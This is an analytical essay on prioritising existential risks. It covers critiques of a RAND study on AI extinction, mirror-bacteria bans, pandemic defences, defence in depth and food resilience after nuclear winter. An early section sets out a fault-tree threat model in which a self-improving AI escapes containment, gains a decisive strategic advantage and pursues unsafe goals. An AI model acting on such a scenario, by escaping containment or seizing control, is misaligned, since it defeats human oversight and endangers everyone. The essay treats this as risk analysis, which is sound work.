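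The same reader thought that critics should name a strategy that would work, since even a superintelligent AI would have only a limited set of tools. That demand is less fair here than in most subjects, because anyone who found a workable route to extinction would have good reason to withhold it as an information hazard. The lack of a public example is therefore weak evidence that none exists. There may also be a workable route that humans have not thought of.

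The critics also cannot simply appeal to superior intelligence. Intelligence helps to find a route to extinction only if one exists, and RAND asked whether one does. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him, but even a grandmaster cannot checkmate with only a king and a knight, because no such checkmate exists. The reader who defended the study's scope conceded that the study probably overestimated how much further robotics had to develop, which suggests that some of its conclusions may soon be out of date.

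### How complete can a list of routes be?

If RAND had found one route that an AI could clearly take all the way to extinction, that would have established a danger and disproved the study's original hypothesis, however hard the other routes were. Finding that three routes are hard could establish safety and prove the hypothesis only if the list of routes was complete, because a fourth might be easier.

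The study still provides some evidence of safety. Two of the obstacles it found, the number of people and how widely they are spread across the planet, would hinder almost any sudden disaster, so they probably also make extinction harder by many routes the study didn't test. They offer less protection against a slow route or one that begins with a takeover.

Knowing how many routes are missing would help. If two teams independently list ten routes each, and five appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's routes. This suggests that it finds about half of all routes. If so, there are about 20 in total. The two lists together contain 15, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way.

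For extinction, this estimate would probably be too low, because researchers read the same books and papers and their lists overlap more than independent lists would. RAND chose its three routes because people already regarded them as existential threats, so almost any other team would have included them. The comparison also misses the routes that worried the Observatory, which no human is likely to think of.

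Barrett and Baum dealt with missing routes differently, by building a fault tree. Engineers use fault trees to study the safety of systems such as nuclear power plants. They put the outcome they want to avoid at the top, and below it the events that could cause it. If an AND gate joins the events, all of them must happen to cause the outcome, but if an OR gate joins them, any one is enough.

In Barrett and Baum's tree, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions are all met. It must be possible for an AI to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, people must build an AI that can begin this process, and attempts to contain it must fail. Attempts to give the AI safe goals must also fail, it must not adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

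The tree does not specify how the AI would kill anyone. An AI that escapes containment gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. The authors assume that if the AI also has unsafe goals, it will use that lead to cause a catastrophe one way or another. This avoids the Observatory's first objection, since there is no list of weapons that could be incomplete. But they also assume the AI can overcome the obstacle RAND concentrated on, the difficulty of killing the last survivors.

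Barrett and Baum still needed lists for other parts of the tree, such as the ways people might build the AI and the ways safety measures might fail. They ended most of these lists with a catch-all for anything they had not thought of. One part of the tree divides failures to make an AI's goals safe into 30 boxes, according to the approach people took, what went wrong and when. Fourteen of these boxes come under a catch-all for either other approaches or other kinds of failure.

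The catch-alls make these lists complete by definition but add no information. If the named ways of building a dangerous AI had a combined probability of 2 per cent, and the unnamed ones could add 0 to 5 per cent, the total would be between 2 and 7 per cent, and most of that range would be a guess. Barrett and Baum did not try to estimate any numbers because too many of the quantities were uncertain.

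They were also unsure how some parts of the tree fit together. It includes four kinds of safety measure that people could build into an AI before it starts to improve itself. They marked the gate joining these measures "AND/OR?" because they did not know whether one would be enough or all four were necessary. If each measure has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, safety fails about 6 per cent of the time when any one is enough, and about 94 per cent of the time when all four are necessary. A list can include every relevant item and still give almost no guidance about the risk if it is unclear how the items combine.

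The tree covers only an AI that improves itself and takes control, so it excludes a person using an obedient AI to kill others. Sienicki and Sienicki's October 2026 analysis is broader and includes deliberate misuse, failures within organisations and pressure from competition. Using what they call a pathway-and-barrier approach, they ask how each stage of a route could lead to the next and which barriers would have to fail. They describe their routes as illustrative, not exhaustive, and do not estimate the probability of extinction.

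They do, however, divide the total probability in a way that leaves nothing out. If *C* is a catastrophe from AI on the scale of civilisation and *E* is an existential outcome, then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*)

A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the two terms together cover every possibility. RAND's survivor test concerns P(*E* | *C*), the chance that a catastrophe becomes permanent. The second term includes futures in which people gradually hand decisions to AI and can never take them back, without any disaster along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who leaves this term out should openly state the assumption that it is zero.

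Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance of happening and a 2 per cent chance of becoming existential if it does. The first term is then 0.1 per cent. If the second term is 1 per cent, the total is 1.1 per cent, and even a perfect defence of the survivors would remove less than a tenth of it. If the second term is close to zero, defending the survivors could remove nearly all of the risk. A funder can use the equation to see which probabilities to ask about, but someone still has to estimate them, and there is even less evidence for the second term than for the first.

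Alvin Moon, who co-wrote the RAND study, has since worked on a method that does not start from particular weapons. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which he also co-wrote, derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Such indicators might give warning of a dangerous change before anyone had identified the route it would take. They are still a proposal, and nobody can check whether they would have predicted an AI catastrophe, because none is on record.

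## Pandemics: banned organisms, priority lists and defences against any pathogen

RAND's researchers could not settle whether a pathogen could kill everyone, so anyone guarding against that possibility has to do so without knowing how likely it is. They also have to decide how wide a range of organisms to target. Governments can ban one kind of organism, draw up a list of dangerous ones, or pay for defences that work against any organism. People have tried or proposed all three in recent years.

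The choice is harder for pandemics than for asteroids because a dangerous disease can come from nature or from an attacker who can adapt to defences.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in either of two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. None exists, and evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to flip all the molecules at once. Scientists might one day be able to build one in a laboratory.

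In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, asked in the journal *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) judged that the ability to make such an organism was at least a decade away. Some of the group had themselves had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most doubted there was any major risk when they began the analysis.

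They changed their minds mainly because of the immune system, which recognises and destroys microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Two of the authors, writing in Think Global Health, compare the problem of recognising a mirror bacterium to putting a left hand into a right-handed glove. If immune defences worked badly against such a bacterium, it might cause fatal infections in an unusually wide range of animals and plants, as well as in people. It might also spread through the environment like an invasive species, because the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have similar trouble with it.

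That last possibility sets mirror bacteria apart from the pandemics that RAND considered, because isolated communities could not keep out bacteria that lived permanently in the environment around them. These communities might also lose crops and livestock to the bacteria. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out deadly infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they call their analysis uncertain and do not predict extinction.

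Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people in some places, but the authors saw no way to use them across whole ecosystems. They also did not trust safeguards built into the organism, such as making it depend on a substance found only in laboratories. These safeguards could fail by accident, and once one mirror bacterium existed, somebody else could make another without them.

They therefore asked governments and institutions not to permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders to say publicly that they won't pay for it. They also wanted controls on a few of the most important precursors, so that anyone trying to make the bacteria would face several difficult and expensive steps. They recommended no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines and cannot reproduce. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting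 in January 2025, makes the same distinction between components and anything that can copy itself.

### Doubts about a ban

Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so every claim about its behaviour is an inference from experiments on molecules and knowledge of ordinary bacteria. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, British science advisers thought that reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but might also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells.

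At a workshop of the US National Academies, one speaker suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating organism, and another thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. There was also a call for research to narrow the gap between experts' assessments, which suggests that the agreement in the *Science* article does not extend to everyone who has studied the question.

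If the doubters are right, scientists would lose little from a ban, because they were unlikely to create mirror life and had few uses for it. In a set of questions and answers, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) sees few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. Adamala and colleagues add that there are other ways to make the useful molecules. This resembles the best argument for the asteroid surveys, that it makes sense to remove even a small risk when doing so requires little sacrifice.

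A ban on mirror life sacrifices little useful research only if it is narrow. Research on mirror molecules and on building ordinary cells from scratch is valuable, but progress in either could bring mirror life closer, so regulators who tried to stop every contributing advance would soon block medical advances too. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of global frameworks that try to anticipate every danger, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Experts have not settled where to draw the line or how to enforce it.

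Another difficulty is that mirror life would be hard to prove safe. The *Science* paper opposes building it unless compelling evidence shows that it is safe, but the most direct test would be to build some. The paper proposes research that avoids this, such as studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules. Such studies could make the danger look smaller or larger, but it is hard to see how they could show that a whole organism would be harmless everywhere.

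### From a warning to a funding ban

After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The two writers in Think Global Health said that, as far as their team knew, all research with that goal had stopped. This is an impressive result for a warning a few months old, although very few people had been doing the research.

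Official bodies took longer to respond. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published a brief calling for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. The firmest step so far is a U.S. funding ban. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for several kinds of dangerous biological research, and a one-line footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. The government had previously funded work towards that goal. The Congressional Research Service (2025) records two National Science Foundation grants in 2019, worth nearly $4 million together, for projects intended to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

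The policy controls federal funding but does not make the research a crime. Institutions that take no federal funds are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to another footnote, stopping all dangerous research of this kind in the United States would require new legislation. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, said in September that no government had yet legislated against mirror-life research and that scientists disagreed about whether any should.

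One country's law would not be enough, because an organism that spread through the environment would cross borders. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, from July 2026, recommends that the United States begin by working with the other scientific powers, above all China. It warns that an agreement only among American allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

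Blocking this route could achieve more than the airport example suggests. Unlike an attacker stopped at the metal detector, a biologist who gives up on mirror bacteria after reading the warning will not look for another way to endanger the world, because she never wanted to. When curious, well-meaning scientists stop, the risk they posed disappears rather than moving to another route.

A statement from Asilomar would not deter a malicious group, but the group would have to do most of the work itself if no respectable laboratory had done it first. Preventing the first mirror bacterium therefore also makes it harder for people who ignore the ban to create one.

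The warning also shows that lists of routes are incomplete. A few people had written about the dangers of mirror life before 2024, but nobody had analysed them thoroughly, and scientists were already accepting grants to work towards creating it. A funder listing biological risks in 2019 would probably have left out mirror life.

### What a list catches

Governments have long controlled dangerous pathogens by listing them. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed organism must meet certain conditions, and inspectors can check that it does. The great advantage of a list is that scientists can quickly find out whether the rules apply to them, and most biological research is unaffected.

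Because a list names specific organisms, it can easily become outdated. It contains only those already recognised as dangerous, so it misses new ones and can miss familiar ones that have changed. Someone who wants to do harm can also read the list and choose an organism that isn't on it.

Screening of DNA orders has this weakness in part. Companies that make DNA for researchers can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and ask the customer to explain any match. This is a useful check because many biological projects have to order DNA, but it detects only sequences that match the database. A bigger problem is that companies may not screen their orders. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, from early 2026, reported that screening was not compulsory for anyone in the United States, although two senators had just introduced a bill to require it.

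According to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, the American policy of July 2026 replaces rules centred on a limited list of pathogens with rules based on the possible consequences of research. It names seven kinds of result, such as making an organism more harmful or bringing back an extinct one, and bars funding for work on any organism if the work is likely to produce such a result and could seriously harm society. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy's provision for unclear cases, arguing that no number of lists can cover everything biologists might do.

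A scientist must now predict what her experiment will do, rather than just look up a name. She must certify in writing whether it could produce one of the seven results, and an independent board reviews the projects that might. If she fails to recognise and report a dangerous result, she can lose her grant and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage infectious disease research in general.

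Some evidence already supports Gronvall's fear. The government suspended 40 projects in 2025 under the order that led to the policy, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. They remain suspended. Federal agencies have 180 days from July to explain how they will apply the policy, so scientists may not know until January 2027 which work it covers. A broader rule covers more dangerous work but also more harmless work, including studies that might help in the next pandemic.

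### From single pathogens to families

The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a different sort of list to tell researchers which diseases most need vaccines, treatments and tests. If WHO leaves out a pathogen, nobody prepares for it. The early versions named individual diseases. In 2024 WHO shifted its attention to whole families of related viruses and bacteria, and in April 2026 it announced research roadmaps for pathogen families, intended to reduce uncertainty about the next pandemic.

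Pathogens in the same family tend to be built alike, so what scientists learn about one often applies to its relatives. A list of families would have covered the virus that causes Covid, which was new to science in late 2019 and so could not have been listed by name. Researchers had already spent years on the related viruses behind SARS and MERS, so they had a good idea which part of the new virus a vaccine should target.

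Preparing for a family of pathogens is less exact than preparing for a single disease. A vaccine against one virus may do little against a related one, and researchers will still need time to adapt it. The families are also based on natural organisms. An engineered organism might belong to a known family but behave differently from its relatives, and a mirror bacterium would be unlike any member of any family.

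### Defences that need no name

Some defences work even when the pathogen is unknown. Most pandemics require a pathogen to spread from person to person many times, so anything that detects or interrupts transmission protects against many diseases, including some that nobody has thought of.

Sequencing wastewater can reveal a pathogen that nobody is testing for. Infected people shed genetic material into the sewers, so one sample can represent a whole town, including people who feel well and have never seen a doctor. The usual laboratory tests detect only the particular pathogen they target, whereas sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in the sample. Software can then search the results for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common from week to week.

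Outbreaks are hard to detect early in sewage because nearly all the genetic material in it comes from harmless sources. If one person in 1,000 is infected instead of one in 100, the pathogen's share of the sample is about a tenth as large, so a laboratory has to sequence roughly ten times as much material to find the same number of fragments. If infections double every week, detecting the outbreak at that earlier stage would give a little over three weeks of extra warning. That time would be very valuable to a country with a large stockpile of masks, but much less so to one waiting many months for a vaccine.

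Good respirators, which are close-fitting masks with filters, interrupt transmission by trapping airborne particles, whatever pathogen those particles carry. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks when respirators prevent more than two-thirds of those infections, because each case then leads to fewer than one new case. If each person would infect ten others, respirators have to prevent more than nine-tenths. People must also have respirators, wear them properly and keep wearing them. Even if that is too much to expect of a whole population, enough good protective equipment for the people who run power stations, farms and hospitals could keep a society alive while it looks for better defences.

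Cleaning indoor air protects people without needing their cooperation. A building can bring in more outdoor air, filter the indoor air, or use ultraviolet light to inactivate airborne microbes. In a well-mixed room where ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, adding equipment equivalent to eight more air changes an hour reduces the concentration of airborne particles to a fifth. Unlike masks, the equipment works before anybody has noticed an outbreak. But it does less for two people talking face to face, and nothing against diseases that don't spread through the air. Someone also has to pay to install and maintain it in a very large number of rooms.

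If half of all transmission happens through shared air in buildings with such equipment, and the equipment prevents 80 per cent of that, it prevents 40 per cent of all infections. Each infected person who would have infected three others then infects 1.8 on average. The outbreak still grows, but masks have to prevent only 45 per cent of the remaining transmission to stop it.

The table compares this kind of defence with vaccine research on listed pathogens and on listed pathogen families. All the inputs are invented. Each result is the chance that a measure covers the next pandemic, multiplied by the share of the harm it would prevent in that case.

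| Measure | Covers a natural pandemic | Covers an engineered one | Harm prevented if covered | Expected benefit, natural | Expected benefit, engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on listed pathogens | 30% | 5% | 60% | 18% | 3% |
| Research on listed families | 80% | 40% | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| Masks and clean air | 90% | 90% | 20% | 18% | 18% |

With these numbers, targeting pathogen families works best against natural pandemics, and general defences work best against an attacker. The list of single pathogens does reasonably well against natural pandemics, which arise regardless of what is on it, but very badly against an attacker, who can avoid everything on it. Other numbers would change the order, but an attacker's ability to choose will usually weaken a specific measure more than a general one.

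Researchers can test general defences before a catastrophe, which is an advantage for funders who want evidence of progress. Ordinary colds and influenza also spread through shared air, so researchers can put air filters in some schools or care homes and not in others, and compare how many people fall ill. A fall in colds would be only weak evidence of how well the filters would work against a far more infectious disease. The savings from fewer sick days might cover much of the cost, but they are a separate benefit from any reduction in extinction risk.

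Even the broadest of these defences, such as masks and clean air, are much less useful against an organism that lives in the environment and attacks crops. Adamala and colleagues also list ways of detecting mirror bacteria among the tools researchers would still have to develop. Funders of defences against "any pathogen" therefore have a good reason to support a ban on mirror bacteria as well, since general measures would be weakest against them.

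### Will future attacks resemble past ones?

Spending on defences against engineered pandemics makes sense only if somebody might cause one, and there is little historical evidence that anyone might. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2023), who works on early detection of pandemics, notes that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five people. That attack was the anthrax letters of 2001. He nevertheless thinks the world is heading for a time when one such attack could kill everyone.

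He expects more people to become capable of an attack as biotechnology gets easier to use. He also expects the people to worry about to be different from ordinary terrorists, because they will sincerely believe that the world would be better without humans. They would see a small attack as pointless suffering and not carry one out, so they would not appear in the record of past attacks.

The danger can grow quickly as more people gain the skill to end humanity, even if nobody's intentions change. Suppose one person in a million would want to do it and would work at it for years. If 1,000 people have the skill, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is about one in 1,000. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, and they assume that people with the skill are no more or less likely than anyone else to want to end humanity.

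Kaufman's argument is a good reason not to treat the historical record as proof of safety. It is a much weaker reason to believe that the danger is real, because the record would be the same if no such people existed. Aum Shinrikyo also fits his description badly, because despite its ambition the cult carried out a smaller attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which killed 14 people. People with extreme aims may be less patient or consistent than he supposes, and if so, the scarcity of smaller attacks is some evidence that such people are rare.

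Readers' most basic objection to the essay was that Kaufman had not shown that a pathogen able to kill everyone could exist, since it would need a combination of properties that may not be possible. They also objected that he had not shown that anyone could design one without a large programme of experiments, which would be beyond a small group, however clever. Killing everyone is also far harder than killing nearly everyone, for the reasons RAND's survivor test illustrates. Kaufman replied that he was using "extinction" slightly loosely, to include a collapse of civilisation that permanently limited humanity's future.

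Another objection was that Kaufman was worrying about the wrong people. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters to a scientist who worked on biological defence for the US government, and measures aimed at amateurs would not have stopped him. A critic added that anyone fixated on human extinction will look for lone fanatics and may overlook large institutions, which are less likely to want extinction but much more likely to kill millions by accident or on purpose. Kaufman agreed that experts in leading laboratories are the greater danger today, but he expects that to change because their number is roughly constant while the number of capable outsiders is growing.

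The evidence on outsiders is mixed. Transformer describes a study by the nonprofit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks, some with an AI chatbot and others with only the internet. Between 5 and 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the chatbots made no significant difference. But the study used models from mid-2025, and AI developers, who test their models for this kind of help, have since become less confident that newer models can't provide it. The article also notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Lack of skill is evidently not the only thing holding people back, so Kaufman's case depends on how many people are willing to attack as well as how many are able.

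His recommendations are a good practical answer to most of this. The value of some, such as stricter checks by companies that sell biological services and safeguards on AI models, depends on who the attacker is likely to be. But early detection, better and cheaper protective equipment, and faster evaluation of vaccines would help against an insider, an amateur or a natural outbreak. They would be worth having against a disease that killed 5 per cent of people, as he told a critic who asked why 5 per cent wasn't bad enough. A funder who rejects his account of future attackers can therefore still accept his case for these defences.

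### When to publish a danger

Kaufman declined to answer several of the objections because the answers would be information hazards. He could say only that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose judgement he trusts, did not think the obstacles were decisive. His critic found this mildly alarming but was not convinced, and said that everything looks easy until somebody tries it. Kaufman conceded that anyone who distrusts experts for withholding some of their reasons should be much more sceptical than he is.

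That is a fair position for both of them, but it makes setting priorities harder. If the best evidence that a route is easy is too dangerous to publish, outsiders can't check it, and they can't tell whether an expert is mistaken or just being discreet. Existential risk researchers who want to block the easiest biological route first would have to rely on a ranking they couldn't see or safely commission.

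The most dangerous part of using a priority list might be commissioning it. The Asterisk interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* criticises US-funded research that looks for viruses capable of causing new pandemics in order to prepare vaccines and treatments in advance. If scientists publicly identify such a virus, everyone with the skill to make it gains access to a weapon, while the vaccine may still be years away. Studying families of viruses offers part of the same benefit without anyone having to announce which member would be worst.

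The researchers who warned about mirror life chose to publish their concerns in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They explained that the organisms were still at least a decade away, which left time to act before the danger existed, and that they wanted other experts to test their reasoning and bring evidence they had missed. In Think Global Health, two of them contrasted this early action with the usual habit of making rules after a technology has done its damage. The *Science* article considers deliberate misuse of mirror bacteria, but it does not discuss whether the warning might give somebody the idea.

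The decision to publish the warning still looks right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without the warning there was a 10 per cent chance that someone would eventually make a mirror bacterium, with 9 points from scientists who meant no harm and 1 point from people who did. If the warning cut the 9 points to 1 and tripled the 1 point to 3, the total would fall to 4 per cent. The scientists who issued the warning could not have persuaded their colleagues to abandon a respectable research goal without telling them why. A newly discovered virus is a much worse candidate for publication, because many people could use the information at once and publishing it would stop few innocent projects.

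Secrecy might not have lasted anyway. RAND considers it unworkable for mirror life because the materials and skills exist all over the world, and thinks it would also make governments suspicious of one another. A companion paper, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), advises governments to be open about the danger, choose their analogies carefully and prepare for objections.

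Experts can often warn that a class of research is dangerous without explaining how to do it, but a ranking of pathogens by how easily they could cause extinction is useful mainly for its details. An advantage of respirators, clean air and wastewater sequencing is that funders can pay for them without asking anyone to compile that ranking.

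## Defence in depth: strengthening the steps that many routes share

Respirators and clean air work against many diseases because they block a step those diseases share. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues applied similar reasoning to extinction as a whole. They proposed organising work by the stage at which it stops a disaster, instead of by the disaster's cause.

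"Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" describes three layers of defence, all of which must fail for humanity to go extinct. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting. *Response* stops it from growing into a global catastrophe that could threaten civilisation. *Resilience* allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and recover, so that it doesn't end in extinction.

Routes with the same cause can get through the layers of defence in different ways. In one of their examples, a faulty warning system leads a government to launch nuclear weapons, and humanity starves because smoke blocks the sun. In another, a conventional war escalates to nuclear weapons, and the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation and are later killed by a disaster that such a civilisation could easily have avoided. Better warning systems would help prevent the accidental war, but diplomacy would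 do more to prevent the escalation. Emergency food would save people from the famine, but well-fed survivors might still be unable to rebuild.

Routes with different causes can also share a stage. A large asteroid impact could darken the sky and ruin harvests much as the accidental nuclear war does, although governments would have to prevent the two in different ways.

### The chance of getting through all three layers

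For any one risk and any stated period, let

- *c* be the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe
- *g* be the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has happened
- *e* be the probability that the global catastrophe causes extinction, given that it has happened.

The probability of extinction from that risk is then

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

If *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.02, then *p* is 0.002, or 1 in 500. Halving any one of *c*, *g* or *e* halves *p* to 1 in 1,000.

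A cut of one percentage point reduces the risk more when the factor being cut is small. Lowering *e* from 2 to 1 per cent halves the risk, but lowering *c* from 20 to 19 per cent reduces it by only a twentieth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which factor they can halve the most times with their budget.

This can mean skipping a layer. When a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so *g* is close to 1 and there is little anyone can do to lower it. The money should go to finding and deflecting asteroids, which lowers *c*, and to securing food supplies, which lowers *e*. For mirror bacteria, by contrast, most of the money should go to prevention, because the scientists who warned about them saw no way to protect whole ecosystems.

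If every halving in a layer cost the same, a funder should spend everything on the cheapest layer. The case for spreading money depends on each halving costing more than the last. Suppose the first halving costs £5 million for *e*, £10 million for *c* and £20 million for *g*, and each further halving in a layer costs twice as much as the one before. A funder with £5 million should spend it all on resilience. A funder with £85 million should halve *e* three times, *c* twice and *g* once, which leaves a sixty-fourth of the original risk. Spending £85 million on resilience alone would pay for only four halvings and leave a sixteenth. Defence in depth is thus mainly a strategy for large budgets, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge.

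They leave open how to divide money between risks. They suggest writing a separate *p* for each risk and making assumptions about how spending changes its three factors, but they don't carry out the calculation. Ord's proportional rule is one answer, though it ignores layers. A foundation can use the three-layer model to decide how to split its ten teams once it has picked a risk. The model helps with picking the risk only when one measure lowers a factor for several risks at once.

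### Feeding people when the sun is blocked

Maintaining food production is the best-studied measure of this kind. A major nuclear war, an extreme volcanic eruption or a large asteroid or comet impact could each fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight for years. Harvests would fail and most deaths would come from hunger, including in countries far from the disaster. Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano from erupting, so only the later layers of defence can protect people from that hazard.

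Baum, Denkenberger and Pearce (2016), in *Alternative Foods as a Solution to Global Food Supply Catastrophes*, proposed foods that need no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood and bacteria fed on natural gas. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, estimated how many people such measures could feed. Most of the 2024 team work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies and promotes these foods.

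They considered a severe case in which a war between Russia and the United States puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. By the end of the second year, the world's croplands would be 16 degrees colder on average and would get 85 per cent less sunlight and 68 per cent less rain. An earlier study they cite estimated that crop production would fall by 89 per cent and that three-quarters of humanity would starve.

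Rivers and colleagues combined those crop losses with 2020 data on population, food stocks and livestock. They then used a model to search for the best use of the available food, month by month, over ten years. The table gives the share of people who could have 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month if everyone else got nothing. Each row adds a measure to those in the rows above it.

| Measures | No food trade between countries | Food trade continues |
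|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste, and animal feed and biofuel crops diverted to people within a year | 29% | 52% |
| Stored food rationed for the coldest years | 37% | – |
| People's needs met before those of animals and biofuels | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

The world had about 7.8 billion people in 2020, so the range runs from feeding roughly 1.2 billion people to feeding everyone with food to spare.

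"Resilient foods" covers cold-tolerant crops moved to the tropics, seaweed, simple greenhouses, sugar made from plant fibre in converted paper mills, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. Together they feed another 17 per cent of humanity without trade and another 40 per cent with it. Trade helps because the countries best placed to produce these foods are often not the ones that need them most. A country with a long coast, for instance, could soon grow more seaweed than its people can eat.

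The 15 per cent figure makes adaptation look better than it should. It is based on each country reserving enough food for only a tenth of its people before giving animals and biofuel plants their usual share. Rivers and colleagues expect high prices to end most of this feed and biofuel use without any planning. The fairer comparison is between the last two rows, where resilient foods still make a very large difference.

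### Whether the food would arrive

Rivers and colleagues call their analysis a best case. They leave out deaths from the war itself, continued fighting, hoarding, damaged power grids, and shortages of fertiliser and seed. They also count only calories, because earlier work found that a well-planned diet of resilient foods could supply most of the nutrients people need.

Some of the building would have to happen very quickly. The seaweed farms alone would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, about 300 times the 2016 rate of production. The greenhouses would cover 190 million hectares, an area almost the size of Mexico. Even a successful programme may come too late for some countries. If trade stopped, many people in Nigeria would starve in the first six months, before the new foods arrived, because food stocks there are low and the harvest comes late in the year.

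There is some historical evidence that rapid change is possible. During the Second World War, British farmers switched from livestock and cash crops to staples, and rationing improved the diet of the poorest. But Britain still had working ports and allies with normal harvests, and Rivers and colleagues note that imported meat may have helped.

Trade is the most doubtful assumption. Several governments banned food exports during the price rises of 2007 and 2008, the early months of Covid and the first year of the war in Ukraine, all of which were minor shocks compared with a nuclear winter. If a few major exporters imposed bans, most other countries could follow. Even without bans, countries would have much less food to sell. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a network model to estimate that many countries would lose between 50 and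 100 per cent of their food imports if sunlight were reduced, and that most would lose 25 to 50 per cent after a collapse of infrastructure of similar size. Trade after the disaster depends partly on resilient foods, since governments are more willing to export when they have enough at home.

Until recently, nearly all of this evidence came from computer models. *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, May 2026) reports the first experiment to grow staple crops in chambers that imitate those conditions. Wheat, canola and potatoes produced viable yields under simulated tropical conditions, which supports the plan to move cold-tolerant crops to the tropics. Under simulated temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The crop models behind current estimates of food supply don't include this kind of failure, so those estimates may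 be too high for temperate countries.

Another gap is the effect of ultraviolet light, which would increase because soot damages the ozone layer. Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, have begun to model this effect on maize. According to Gizmodo, they expect soot from even a regional nuclear war to cut annual maize production by 7 per cent. Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, estimate that even a 10 per cent loss of agriculture could kill about 500 million people.

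### Three hazards, but mostly one

The benefit of a measure that works on a shared step depends on the combined size of the risks, not on how many there are. Food preparations, for example, help after wars, eruptions and impacts. Rivers and colleagues cite yearly chances of about 1 per cent for nuclear war, 0.01 per cent for a supervolcanic eruption and 0.0001 per cent for a large impact. On those figures, nuclear war accounts for 99 per cent of the chance that someone will need the food.

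That overstates nuclear war's share, because many nuclear wars would not darken the sky so severely. *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2017) uses a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 20 per cent chance that such a war would cause mass starvation in the United States. Multiplying these gives a 0.06 per cent yearly chance of mass starvation there from nuclear war. Nuclear war's share is then about 86 per cent, and nearly all the rest is volcanic. A funder who could halve the chance of nuclear war for the same money would do almost as well as one who halved the harm from all three hazards, and would also make deaths from the blasts less likely. Rivers and colleagues agree that preventing the war is the best outcome.

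Preparing to produce resilient foods is attractive mainly because it is cheap. The research and pilot plants would cost an estimated $30 million to $300 million, though building the farms and factories after the disaster would cost vastly more. In the scenario without trade, resilient foods feed about 1.3 billion extra people. If the yearly chance of a disaster on this scale is 0.06 per cent and the preparations stay useful for 20 years, spending $300 million works out at about $19 per life saved on average. Even if the plan had only a one in ten chance of working, the figure would be about $190.

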